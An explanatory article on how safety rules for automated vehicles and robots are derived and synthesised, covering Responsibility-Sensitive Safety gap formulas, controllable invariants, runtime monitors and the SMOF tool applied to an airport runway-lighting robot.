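# Automatic generation of safety rules for autonomous driving, and why it becomes infeasible for complex scenarios

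## What a safety rule is and what it means to generate one

A safety rule for an automated vehicle consists of a condition on what the vehicle can observe and a response it must make when the condition holds. For example, a rule may require the vehicle to brake hard once the car ahead comes too close. Some rules instead list the actions the vehicle may choose from. Engineers can write these rules by hand. Generating them automatically, which computer scientists call synthesis, means computing them from a model of how the vehicle and its surroundings move.

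The idea is older than automated driving. Masson's thesis on robots, *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019), recounts how Ramadge and Wonham introduced supervisory control in 1987. In this method, an algorithm builds a controller from a model of a machine and a set of properties that the machine must satisfy. The best-known mathematical rules for road vehicles are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. They worked out the safe distances and required responses by hand. Algorithms can now derive comparable rules for simple situations, such as a vehicle that must stop before a fixed point. At a crowded junction, the computation becomes infeasible or nobody can supply the model it needs.

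### One car and one obstacle

For example, suppose an automated car is alone in its lane and a broken-down lorry is standing across the road ahead. The car is the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle whose behaviour the rules govern. Two numbers describe its situation: its distance from the lorry and its speed. Each pair of values is a state, and the set of all possible pairs is the state space.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, here a collision with the lorry. The safety requirement expresses the hazard as a condition on states, namely that the gap must stay above zero. A state that violates the requirement is a catastrophic state, and Masson assumes that the vehicle cannot recover from one. A warning state is still safe, but the vehicle can move from it to a catastrophic state in one step.

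A runtime monitor, simple and separate from the rest of the software, checks the rules while the vehicle drives. When it detects a warning state, it intervenes, for example by braking fully or limiting the steering. Masson divides interventions into actions, which change the state of the machine, and interlocks, which only forbid a change, for instance by blocking a command to accelerate. In her scheme, a safety rule pairs a warning state with an intervention, and the rules that together prevent a given hazard form a safety strategy. In one of her examples, a robot must stay below a maximum speed. The monitor starts braking at a somewhat lower speed, and the engineer sets the margin for the worst case, accounting for both the robot's dynamics and the monitor's reaction time.

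*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response", usually braking to a halt. The condition may use only present quantities, such as the current gap and speeds, so that a computer can check it immediately. The rule must ensure that a vehicle avoids a collision if it starts the response while the condition holds. A monitor therefore has to start the response before the condition fails.

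### Why a rule must look ahead

The state includes both the gap to the lorry and the car's speed, so the obvious rule of braking when the gap gets small is not enough. Hasuo gives 8 m/s² as an example value for emergency braking. At that rate, and with no delay, a car that starts to brake 5 metres from the lorry stops in time from 30 km/h. From 72 km/h, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 64 km/h. At 72 km/h, a collision is certain once the gap falls below 25 metres, even though the car has not yet touched anything.

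States of this kind are called inevitable collision states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour satisfies the requirement not to hit the wall but is clearly unsafe. A useful rule has to keep the vehicle from entering these states as well as from hitting the lorry. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and counts only contact as catastrophic. At 72 km/h, its warning states then lie within two metres of the lorry, where no intervention can prevent a collision. If it also counts inevitable collision states as catastrophic, the warning states lie farther away, where full braking can still prevent one.

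What remains after this subtraction is a controllable invariant, a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the vehicle safe for ever. For the lorry, it contains every combination of gap and speed from which the car can still stop. Other authors call it a control-invariant set, and Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish it from a forward-invariant set, in which one particular controller keeps the vehicle. The difference matters for the choice of rules because a controllable invariant requires only that a safe choice exists, whichever controller makes it.

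Wang and colleagues explain that, by a theorem of Nagumo, checking the edge of the set is enough to show that a vehicle can stay in the set for ever, so there is no need to check infinitely many possible futures. If at every point of the edge the vehicle has some action that moves it along the edge or back inside, it never has to leave. In the example of the car and the lorry, the car is exactly on the edge at 72 km/h and 25 metres. Full braking moves it along the edge, with gap and speed shrinking together until it stops at the bumper.

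The set depends on the car's abilities, the road and what other road users do. On a slippery surface that halves the braking rate, the 25 metres become 50. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car surrounded by other cars can take no action that guarantees none of them will hit it. Hasuo concludes that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about other road users, and he likens these assumptions to contracts. In engineering, a contract is a guarantee that holds on condition that the surroundings meet a stated assumption. The lorry example also relies on an assumption, which is that the lorry does not roll towards the car.

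### Monitoring, verification and synthesis

People often confuse three tasks that involve safety rules. In monitoring, a program compares an existing rule with the current drive or a recorded one. In verification, the rule also exists, and the engineer checks whether the vehicle stays safe in every run that the model allows. In synthesis, there is no rule yet, and an algorithm has to find one. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) divides the research on automated driving in much this way.

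Suppose a designer writes the rule "brake fully from 30 metres". A monitor measures the gap and brakes at 30 metres, whether or not that distance is safe. Verification checks the rule against a model and finds a counterexample, such as a car at 90 km/h, which needs 39 metres to stop. A synthesis algorithm starts from the same model without a proposed distance and returns the condition for safe braking, a minimum gap that grows with speed.

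Masson notes that exhaustive verification can fail because a complex system has too many states. A monitor avoids this problem because it deals with one run at a time, but it provides no evidence about runs it has not checked.

Some of the terms can be misleading. Masson uses "monitor synthesis" to mean that a tool translates a property into a program that checks it, but somebody still has to come up with the property. Mehdipour and colleagues use "online verification" for a check of all behaviours that are possible from the present moment on. It is easy to confuse with monitoring because both take place while the car drives.

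For the inputs of synthesis, a good example is a train that must stop before the end of the track it may use, which is the lorry problem on rails. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, supply their algorithm with the following:

- a model of motion, in this case differential equations for position and speed, with a timer that limits how long the train runs between two decisions;
- the available actions, which are to accelerate at one fixed rate or to brake at another;
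- assumptions, for example that the brakes work and that braking never makes the train roll backwards (in traffic this is also the place for limits on what other road users do);
- the safety requirement, that the train stays short of the end point.

Such a model is a hybrid system, since it combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. The engineer leaves blanks in it, and the algorithm fills them with formulas. One formula describes the controllable invariant, and the others state when each action is allowed. Braking is always allowed, but acceleration is allowed only while enough distance remains, according to a formula derived in the next section. Together, the formulas make up a control envelope, which describes all the actions any controller may choose in each state. Kabra and colleagues argue for automating this part because, they write, engineers are good at describing a system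 and listing its actions, but the exact conditions for safety are much harder to find, and most first designs are wrong.

### Two tests, and the car that never moves

Kabra and colleagues require any solution to be safe, meaning that every run that starts in the controllable invariant and takes only allowed actions satisfies the requirement. The solution must also allow at least one action in every state of the invariant.

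The second condition is needed because, in a logical model, rules that forbid every action leave no runs at all, so no run breaks the requirement and the rules count as safe. A real car keeps moving even when no action is permitted. Rules can forbid every action by accident when several apply at once. Masson imagines a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front, and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. If both cars are too close, it cannot obey both rules.

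A car that never moves passes both tests, because it hits nothing and can always brake, but it is useless. A strategy therefore needs a third quality, permissiveness, which is how much useful behaviour it still allows. A rule that applies full braking whenever the gap is under 100 metres would protect the car from the lorry at up to 144 km/h, but the car could never pull up behind a queue at a traffic light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat usefulness as a goal of RSS in its own right, arguing that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

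Unlike the two tests, permissiveness is a matter of degree, and researchers measure it in several ways, which the section on lists of hazards defines formally. Kabra and colleagues prefer the solution with the larger controllable invariant and, if the invariants are equal, the one that allows more actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three kinds of monitor by the set of states in which each leaves the driving command unchanged. A monitor with a larger set interferes less often. By both measures, a strategy that brakes late is more permissive than one that brakes early, provided that both are safe.

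### Why developers keep the rules separate

A monitor can protect a vehicle without any knowledge of how the driver, human or machine, makes decisions. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Such a monitor also suits driving software that is too complex to verify, especially components trained on data, such as neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor does not become harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change that controller.

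Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes one death per million hours, and they assume society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety through road testing would take about 30 billion miles, and testing would have to start over after any change to the planning software.

Industry has adopted this separation, though not always with simple rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories proposed by the company's learned driving model. Waymo (2026) calls this layer independent, but also "AI-based", so it is not a simple rule set that an engineer could read and prove correct. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software justified the company's caution about relying on a single end-to-end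 AI system by saying that even the best models still hallucinate.

Separating the monitor from the controller has limits. Masson mentions a monitor that relies on the same perception of the world as the controller it supervises, and so may have the same errors. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guarantee no longer holds when the real vehicle deviates significantly from the model, and that having a monitor does not remove the need for confidence in the main controller.

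### Intractable and undecidable

In computer science, a problem is intractable when an algorithm could solve it in principle, but the computation required grows too fast for realistic cases. If a method tries 100 values of each variable, gap and speed give 10,000 combinations. Adding three vehicles with two variables each raises the number to 10¹⁶. Hobbs and colleagues use the word in this sense when they warn that computing safe sets in advance may become intractable for complex systems with many variables.

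A problem is undecidable when no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Faster computers help with some intractable problems but not with undecidable ones, although particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be easy.

Neither term covers cases where nobody can write down a realistic model. Mehdipour and colleagues found that most verification methods for automated driving deal with vehicle following and lane keeping or changing, because it is hard to produce suitable models of the surroundings and formal versions of all the rules of the road.

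## Deriving the rule for stopping before an obstacle

When a car approaches a stationary lorry on a straight road, school mechanics is enough to derive the safety rule by hand. Let v be the car's speed and B its braking rate. Full braking brings the car to rest after v/B seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2B) metres, and the gap to the lorry must exceed this distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a braking rate of 6 m/s², the distance is 33.3 metres, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

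The states in which the gap exceeds this distance form the controllable invariant for the lorry. Braking keeps the car inside it, because after t seconds the gap and the remaining stopping distance have both shrunk by vt − Bt²/2. No larger controllable invariant exists, because a vehicle that cannot stay safe by braking for ever cannot stay safe by any other strategy, as Kabra and colleagues point out for their train.

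### Allowing for the time between decisions

A real controller makes decisions at intervals. Suppose it decides every half second, and the car is 34 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s. The gap is just above the 33.3 metres the car needs to stop, so a monitor that checks only the stopping distance lets the car accelerate. Half a second later, after accelerating at 2 m/s², the car is travelling at 21 m/s and is 23.75 metres from the lorry. It now needs 36.75 metres to stop.

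Acceleration therefore needs a stricter condition. If T is the longest time between two decisions and A is the car's acceleration in the meantime, the car may accelerate only if

gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

The three terms are:

- vT, the distance the car covers at its present speed before the next decision, which is 10 metres in the example;
- AT²/2, the extra distance it covers because it is accelerating, which is 0.25 metres;
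- (v + AT)²/2B, the distance it then needs to stop from its new, higher speed, which is 36.75 metres.

The sum is 47.0 metres. Kabra and colleagues reach the same condition by requiring that the vehicle still be inside the controllable invariant after accelerating for one full interval. Their algorithm automates this calculation. More frequent decisions shorten the distance, and with one every tenth of a second, 36.0 metres is enough.

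The reaction time is easy to leave out. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) found that the dynamic window algorithm, a 1997 method for steering robots around obstacles, neglects the robot's reaction time in its condition for a safe speed. For the car in the example, the same omission would make the gap 13.7 metres too short.

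The rule is also rather blunt if the car can only accelerate or brake at the full rate, because a car 46 metres from the obstacle would then have to brake hard. Mitsch and colleagues refine it by replacing A with the acceleration the controller intends to use. In the example, the car may hold its speed if the gap exceeds 43.3 metres, and it may brake gently at 2 m/s² if the gap exceeds 39.8 metres. It has to brake fully only when the gap is near 33.3 metres. A separate formula covers braking that would bring the car to rest before the next decision, because the ordinary one would treat the car as rolling backwards after it stopped.

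The braking rate depends on the road. If a slippery surface halves it to 3 m/s², the clear distance the car needs before it may accelerate rises from 47.0 to 83.75 metres. This figure assumes that the car still accelerates at the full 2 m/s². Mitsch and colleagues deliberately allow for full acceleration combined with weaker braking, because a robot may accelerate on good ground and then have to brake on bad ground.

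Their proofs also cover measurement errors. An error in position increases the required distance by the same amount. An error in speed has a larger effect because the controller has to use the highest speed that fits the measurement. If the speedometer shows 20 m/s but may be wrong by 1 m/s, the required distance rises from 47.0 to 51.1 metres.

### Following a moving car

If the obstacle is a moving car, it also needs some distance to stop, and the car behind can take this into account. The RSS rule for two cars travelling in the same direction, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived, requires a gap of at least

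vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/2B − w²/2L

or zero if this expression is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w that of the car in front. The rule has four parameters:

- ρ, the response time, which is how long the rear car may take before it starts to brake;
- A, the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time;
- B, the braking rate that the rear car must at least achieve afterwards;
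- L, the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the car in front.

The first three terms are the same as for the lorry, with the response time in place of the interval between decisions. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car needs to stop. To prove the formula, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it is allowed to while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. They assume that the front car brakes harder than the rear car. Once the two cars have reached the same speed, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either at the start or at the end, so it is enough to check these two moments.

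Hasuo stresses that the proof depends on this assumption about the brakes. Suppose instead that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². With a response time of half a second, the formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But the rear car gets 1.9 metres closer before it has slowed to the front car's speed, so the cars collide if the gap is smaller than that. *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sidorenko and others noticed this problem in RSS and in 2022 derived separate formulas for a follower with better brakes and one with worse brakes than the car ahead.

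### How the parameters decide whether the rule is usable

The table applies the formula to two cars both travelling at 20 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s². The last column shows how many cars could pass per hour in one lane if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

| Response time | Own braking | Braking of the car ahead | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
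| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 0.8 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 50.0 m | 1,310 |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.8 m | 1,130 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

For the same two cars, the same formula gives gaps of 22.0 and 65.4 metres. The shorter gap puts the car 1.1 seconds behind the one ahead and fits into dense traffic. The longer gap is 3.3 seconds, and other drivers will keep moving into it, so the car has to fall back each time to restore it.

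Hasuo describes the rear car's braking rate as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Raising this rate from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the required gap from 40.4 to 22.0 metres, but the car must then brake harder, at 6 m/s², whenever the gap becomes too small.

The braking of the car ahead is the hardest parameter to set because the rear car cannot measure it. If the car ahead brakes harder than the rule assumes, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. If the assumed value is very high, the rule covers almost every case, but the car drives extremely defensively. At the extreme, shown in the last row of the table, it has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set these parameters, because they determine what any driver, human or machine, may assume about others.

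### The required response and why it is enough

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the required one. A collision need not be near at that point, because the formula already includes time to respond. As long as the gap is large enough, the rear car may accelerate or brake as it likes within its limits, so *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) treats RSS as a control envelope. When the situation becomes dangerous, the rear car must begin its proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except exceed the maximum acceleration. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least B until the gap is large enough again. If it stops and the gap is still too small, it must not start moving. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than L.

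Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. They divide the drive into stretches that each begin in a situation that is not dangerous. If the situation stays that way, the cars cannot collide, because the gap would first have to become too small. If the situation becomes dangerous, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. A stopped car waits until it may drive on, which starts the next stretch. Since no stretch contains a collision and each ends where the next can begin, the whole drive is free of collisions. The proof does not require predicting traffic more than one braking manoeuvre ahead.

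When many cars are nearby, the ego vehicle applies the rule to each one separately to get an upper limit on its own acceleration, then obeys the lowest limit. The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of cars, and the limits never conflict. This works because the rules chosen by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't require a front car to speed up when another car approaches from behind. If they did, the front car could face the same conflict as Masson's car in the previous section, which had to brake and accelerate at once. Resolving such conflicts would require considering all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation.

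If every road user complies with the rules and stays within the assumed limits, there are no collisions. The paper calls this "utopia". The result does not apply when some drivers break the rules.

### Cars side by side, oncoming cars and junctions

A car can also collide with a neighbour by drifting sideways. RSS measures positions along and across the lane, so a bend in the road does not count as sideways movement. The sideways rule assumes that two neighbouring cars accelerate towards each other during the response time, then brake sideways until neither is moving sideways. A small distance must remain between them at the end, because real cars weave slightly.

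Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along and across the lane, so RSS counts a situation as dangerous only if the cars violate both safe distances. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this definition. The required response depends on which distance the cars violated last. Cars driving side by side are already too close along the lane, so if they begin to converge, they must stop moving towards each other. If one car is behind the other in the same lane, the rear car must brake. When another driver fails to respond properly, the ego vehicle must also swerve or brake to avoid a collision, if it can do so without causing another.

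For two cars approaching each other in the same lane, the rule adds their stopping distances. The car on the wrong side has to brake harder. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, and the car on the wrong side brakes at 6 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they need a gap of 112.4 metres, using the same response time and acceleration as for the lorry.

Junctions are harder because the roads cross and no single lane can serve as a reference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a T-junction where a car approaches from a side road with a stop sign. Measured against the main road, this car is moving sideways very fast, so a car on the main road would have to slow down for it despite having the right of way. In another example, a car between two routes of different shape would have to stay straight to satisfy one neighbour and follow a curve to satisfy the other. The researchers therefore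 had to redefine distance and order for crossing routes and add rules about priority. A later section describes how other researchers extended RSS to manoeuvres that must reach a goal.

### What counts as safe

RSS assumes that a car ahead keeps moving forwards and brakes within a known limit. Mitsch and colleagues assume less. In their models, a robot moves along curves on a plane, and an obstacle may change direction at any moment and move at any speed up to a known maximum. The robot cannot always prevent such an obstacle from running into it, so they compare several definitions of safety, which differ in the collisions the robot must prevent and the distance it must keep.

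Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The required distance is calculated as for the lorry, and is 47.0 metres with the same speed, brakes and reaction time as in that example.

Passive safety means the robot is never in a collision while it is moving. If something hits it after it has stopped, the other party is responsible. The robot must therefore allow for the distance the obstacle can cover before the robot has stopped. In the example, the reaction takes half a second and braking takes 3.5 seconds, so stopping takes 4 seconds in total. A pedestrian who walks towards the car at 2 m/s adds 8 metres, which raises the required distance to 55.0 metres. Another car that may drive at 20 m/s in any direction adds 80 metres, which raises it to 127.0 metres.

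A robot that satisfies this definition may still stop directly in the path of a vehicle that is too close to stop in time. Passive-friendly safety prevents this by requiring the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop as well. The extra distance is what the obstacle travels while reacting and braking. If the other car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², this adds 43.3 metres, for a total of 170.3 metres.

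RSS requires a gap of 22.0 metres for the same car, braking at 6 m/s², when it and the car ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s. The difference comes almost entirely from what each model assumes about the other car. A robot among people in a hall has good reason to expect that somebody will suddenly turn round, but on a motorway, a rule based on that expectation would require gaps so large that the road would be almost empty.

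Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and offer another definition for places with lanes. Under passive orientation safety, the robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see, and it must always be able to stop within its field of view. If it were also responsible for obstacles it can't see, one close behind it would force it to stop, even though driving on would be safer.

All of these results were proved with KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a proof about hybrid systems. The proofs use symbols for the speeds, rates and times, so they hold for all values. The user supplied the key ideas, such as the condition that stays true throughout the drive, and the program filled in the details. Static safety took about 30,000 steps and 89 seconds, passive-friendly safety about 69,000 steps and 407 seconds, and passive orientation safety about 174,000 steps and 1,006 seconds.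 Most of this time was spent on arithmetic.

The paper also proves that the robots can make progress, which a safety proof alone does not show. The proof that a robot can always cross a junction, for example, assumes that the other vehicle keeps moving at or above some minimum speed. If the other vehicle stopped in the middle, the robot would wait forever.

### Are the rules too cautious?

Critics object that rules for the worst case make a car too cautious to be useful. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe following distance on an icy hill is very different from the one on flat, dry pavement. A car that always kept the larger distance would be safe, but few people would want to use it. The same problem arises on a wet patch. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² while the car ahead might still be on dry road and brake at 8 m/s², the required gap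 is 58.8 metres. If the rear car knew that the car ahead was on the same wet surface and could brake at no more than 4 m/s², the required gap would be 33.8 metres.

Several researchers have used recorded traffic to find more realistic parameters. Hasuo's example values, a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², come from a 2020 study in which Xu, Wang and Wu calibrated RSS for car-following using recordings of everyday driving. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) mentions one study that chose parameters using highD, a collection of recordings from German motorways, and another that calibrated RSS for cars cutting in. *SafeCast* (2025), which describes a system for predicting the movements of other road users, estimates their acceleration and braking limits from recorded movements to make the rules less cautious. It uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on motorways. Increasing the response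 time from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds is enough to raise the required gap in the table from 34.1 to 50.0 metres, so calibration has not settled how large the gap should be.

Recordings of traffic can show that a parameter value makes a car more cautious than human drivers. They are much weaker evidence that a less cautious value is safe, because drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, and a recording of ordinary traffic may contain no emergency stops. The proof needs a braking limit that the car ahead will not exceed, but a limit estimated from such data only reflects how hard people usually brake.

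Supporters of RSS reply that every driver relies on assumptions of this kind. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) observes that people who follow another car do not expect it to brake like a racing car. On this view, the parameters express how a society balances safety against usefulness, and they may differ from place to place. *Vision Zero* (2019) presents a version of RSS for driver-assistance systems as a way to eliminate accidents without reducing the flow of traffic. It expects most drivers to accept mild interventions, as they accept electronic stability control. The guarantee, however, holds only if everybody on the road complies with the parameters, and the table shows that the flow of traffic depends strongly on the parameters chosen.

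This reply seems right about the mathematics, since the formula is correct for any parameters that satisfy its assumptions. But someone still has to choose the numbers, which is difficult, and standards bodies have begun to address this by listing reasonable assumptions.

Other researchers try to make the rules less cautious without assuming that other cars will brake more gently. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* proposes dividing a car's operating conditions into small regions with narrow limits and proving safety for each. A car on a dry, level road would then not have to keep the distance needed on an icy hill. Hasuo mentions an extension that allows swerving as well as braking, which shortens the required gap when there is free space alongside. Sidorenko's formulas also aim to shorten the gap, by using the two cars' actual braking abilities instead of a cautious minimum.

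Hoffmann and colleagues address the opposite danger, that fixed parameters may not be cautious enough. A fault or a protective system in the car can reduce its braking power. In the table, a drop from 6 to 4 m/s² raises the required gap from 22.0 to 40.4 metres, so a car still using the old value would be much too close. Their system predicts when such a limit will take effect and adjusts the parameters beforehand, so that the car can fall back gradually. They proved that this adjustment preserves the guarantees of RSS and tested the system in a driving simulator. In their measurements, the checks took less than 1% of the computer's processing capacity. The method needs information about the ego vehicle's brakes, which the car can monitor, but it still relies on an assumption about the brakes of the car ahead.

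## Generating rules from a list of hazards

The rules in the previous section protect a vehicle from one hazard, collision, and people had to derive each formula by hand. A monitor for a whole machine must handle more hazards, and engineers must decide which intervention it should use for each one, and when. According to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, engineers typically wrote such rules case by case, for monitors with very few interventions, such as an irreversible power cut. The Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF), from the same laboratory, automates the choice and timing of interventions. Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) present it in *SMOF* as a complete procedure, from hazard analysis to a set of rules.

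The fullest worked example, in Masson's thesis, is an airport robot rather than a road car. The French company Sterela was developing it to take over the job of measuring the brightness of runway lights, which people do at night, typically between 1 and 4 a.m. The robot has four wheels and an arm on its right side that holds a light sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps as it drives at up to 1.4 m/s (5 km/h). The operator supervises it from the end of the runway and cannot see it in the dark.

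### From hazards to safety invariants

The hazard analysis starts from diagrams of a normal mission, which show the messages between operator and robot and the conditions that should hold. The engineers combine each message and condition with guide words such as "no" and "other than" and ask what would happen. For example, "load map" combined with "other than" means the operator loads the wrong map, which could send the robot through a prohibited area. For the runway robot, 47 messages and 24 conditions produced 1,623 possible deviations. The engineers interpreted 226 of them, gave 97 a severity above zero, and identified ten hazards.

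A monitor could deal with only four of the ten. The others required operating rules, such as having the control tower check that the runway is closed to aircraft, or a change to the robot's mechanical structure. In an earlier project on a Kuka factory robot, the monitor could handle seven of 13 safety requirements.

The engineers then turn each remaining hazard into a safety invariant, a condition on observable quantities that must always hold. The runway robot has four:

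- it must not exceed a maximum speed;
- it must not move while its communication link is down;
- it must not enter a prohibited zone;
- it must not collide with an obstacle.

Some hazards translate directly into an invariant, but deriving the communication rule took intermediate steps. The hazard was that the robot might block the runway during an emergency landing. For the robot to drive itself away, its battery, navigation system and motors would have to be reliable, so the engineers decided that the operator would fetch it instead. The operator must know where it is to do this, so the robot may not move without contact with the operator.

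Masson points out that no method exists for this translation, which depends on the engineer's expertise. LAAS-CNRS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela* lists five invariants for the same robot. One forbids the robot from falling, and another forbids it from travelling without contact only if the distance is long. SMOF generates rules only for the list it receives, so a hazard the engineers overlook gets no rule.

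### What the monitor observes and what it can do

SMOF replaces exact measurements with a few classes of values. For the speed invariant, the classes are "below the margin", "within the margin" and "at or above the maximum". The engineer also rules out impossible changes, such as a jump from the lowest class to the highest. The tool builds all the states and marks the warning states. In this small model, the only one is "within the margin".

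The boundaries between the classes still come from physics. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.4 m/s, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². It needs 1.7 metres and 1.9 seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 5 km/h covers another 2.6 metres in that time, so "close" has to begin at least 4.3 metres away. Sterela calculated the real distance for pedestrians at that speed because no vehicle may be on the runway while the robot works. Once the boundary is fixed, the search uses the classes instead of distances in metres.

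An intervention's effect is to remove some transitions from the model, and it may have static or sequential preconditions. A static precondition concerns the current state. For example, a lock that keeps a robot's arm from extending works only if the arm is still folded. A sequential precondition concerns the state immediately before the current one. For example, braking keeps the speed below the maximum only if the speed has just entered the margin, because a robot that has been in the margin for longer may already be too close to the limit.

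The choice of interventions also affects safety. Many monitors can only shut the machine down, which keeps a person trapped if the robot has crushed them against an object. Masson cites research showing that most accidents between people and robots involve this kind of crushing.

A strategy may assign several interventions to a warning state, or none. The only strategy SMOF finds for the speed invariant is to brake within the margin.

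### Safety and permissiveness as formulas

The states and transitions form a graph, and a strategy removes some of its transitions. SMOF expresses the requirements on the remaining graph in computation tree logic, a notation for what can happen along its paths. In this notation, A means "on every path", E means "on some path", G means "always" and F means "at some point".

- **Safety** is AG ¬cata. On every path from the initial state, the system never enters a catastrophic state.
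- **Simple permissiveness** is EF s for every non-catastrophic state s. The system can reach each of these states from the initial state.
- **Universal permissiveness** is AG EF s for every non-catastrophic state s. Wherever the system has got to, it can still reach each of these states.

SMOF requires universal permissiveness unless the user relaxes this requirement. The prohibited zone shows how this differs from simple permissiveness. The monitor's only intervention there is a full stop, which it applies when the robot comes close to the zone. The stopped robot stays close to the zone, so the stop remains active. The strategy is simply permissive because the robot could reach every non-catastrophic state before the intervention, but it is not universally permissive because the robot then cannot leave until a person moves it. A car that stopped permanently in a motorway lane would have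 the same defect.

Both definitions concern what is possible in the model. EF s holds if at least one path leads to s, even if that path depends on a pedestrian stepping aside, so permissiveness does not guarantee that the robot will finish its work.

### How the search works

SMOF builds a tree of partial strategies by assigning interventions to one warning state after another. During the search, it calls NuSMV, a model checker (a program that determines whether a finite model satisfies a formula). The search uses a branch-and-bound algorithm, which abandons a branch as soon as it can show that the branch contains no acceptable strategy. Because interventions only remove transitions, once a partial strategy has cut every path to a required state, adding more interventions cannot restore one. SMOF can therefore discard every strategy that contains that partial strategy.

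The program has three variants. An exhaustive search returns every acceptable strategy. A somewhat faster variant returns all the minimal strategies, in which every intervention is necessary for safety, along with some others. If either of these finds nothing, no solution exists for the model. The fastest variant returns only some of the minimal strategies, and possibly none, especially when interventions have sequential preconditions.

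*Model-Checking and Game theory for Synthesis of Safety Rules* (Machin, Dufossé et al., 2015) compares the search with another program, based on game theory, that treats the problem as a game between the monitor and an adversary trying to cause the hazard. LAAS-CNRS decided against this program because of its performance.

### One obstacle and 16 warning states

The collision invariant was the hardest of the four. Masson first modelled a single obstacle as a point, with four observations:

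- its sideways position, in six classes (far left, close on the left, in line with the platform, in line with the arm, close on the right, far right);
- its position along the robot's path, in three classes (far ahead, close ahead, level with the robot);
- whether the robot is moving;
- whether the obstacle is tall or low.

The robot's two original laser sensors could not distinguish a lamp from a person, so the monitor would have had to keep the arm away from everything, including the lamps the robot was there to measure. The engineers added a third sensor on the arm so that the monitor could recognise low obstacles on that side. It treats obstacles everywhere else as tall. *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring* (Masson, Guiochet and colleagues, 2017) presents this kind of influence on the robot's design as one of the project's lessons.

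Two of the 54 combinations these classes allow are catastrophic. The moving robot's platform hits an obstacle in one, and its arm hits a tall obstacle in the other. Contact while the robot is stationary is not considered catastrophic, as in Mitsch and colleagues' passive safety. The robot is also not responsible for anything that runs into it from behind, but to protect stationary objects behind it, two further invariants limit its direction and how sharply it turns.

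SMOF identified 16 warning states. With a full stop as the only intervention, a safe strategy exists, but the robot stops whenever any obstacle comes close. Because a lamp won't move away as a person might, the robot would stop at the first lamp and never measure it.

Most machines can do their work without entering their warning states. Excessive speed, for example, is dangerous and serves no purpose. But the runway robot has to work in warning states because it must drive with its arm over a lamp. Similarly, a car passing parked vehicles in a narrow street could not get through if a rule stopped it near every obstacle.

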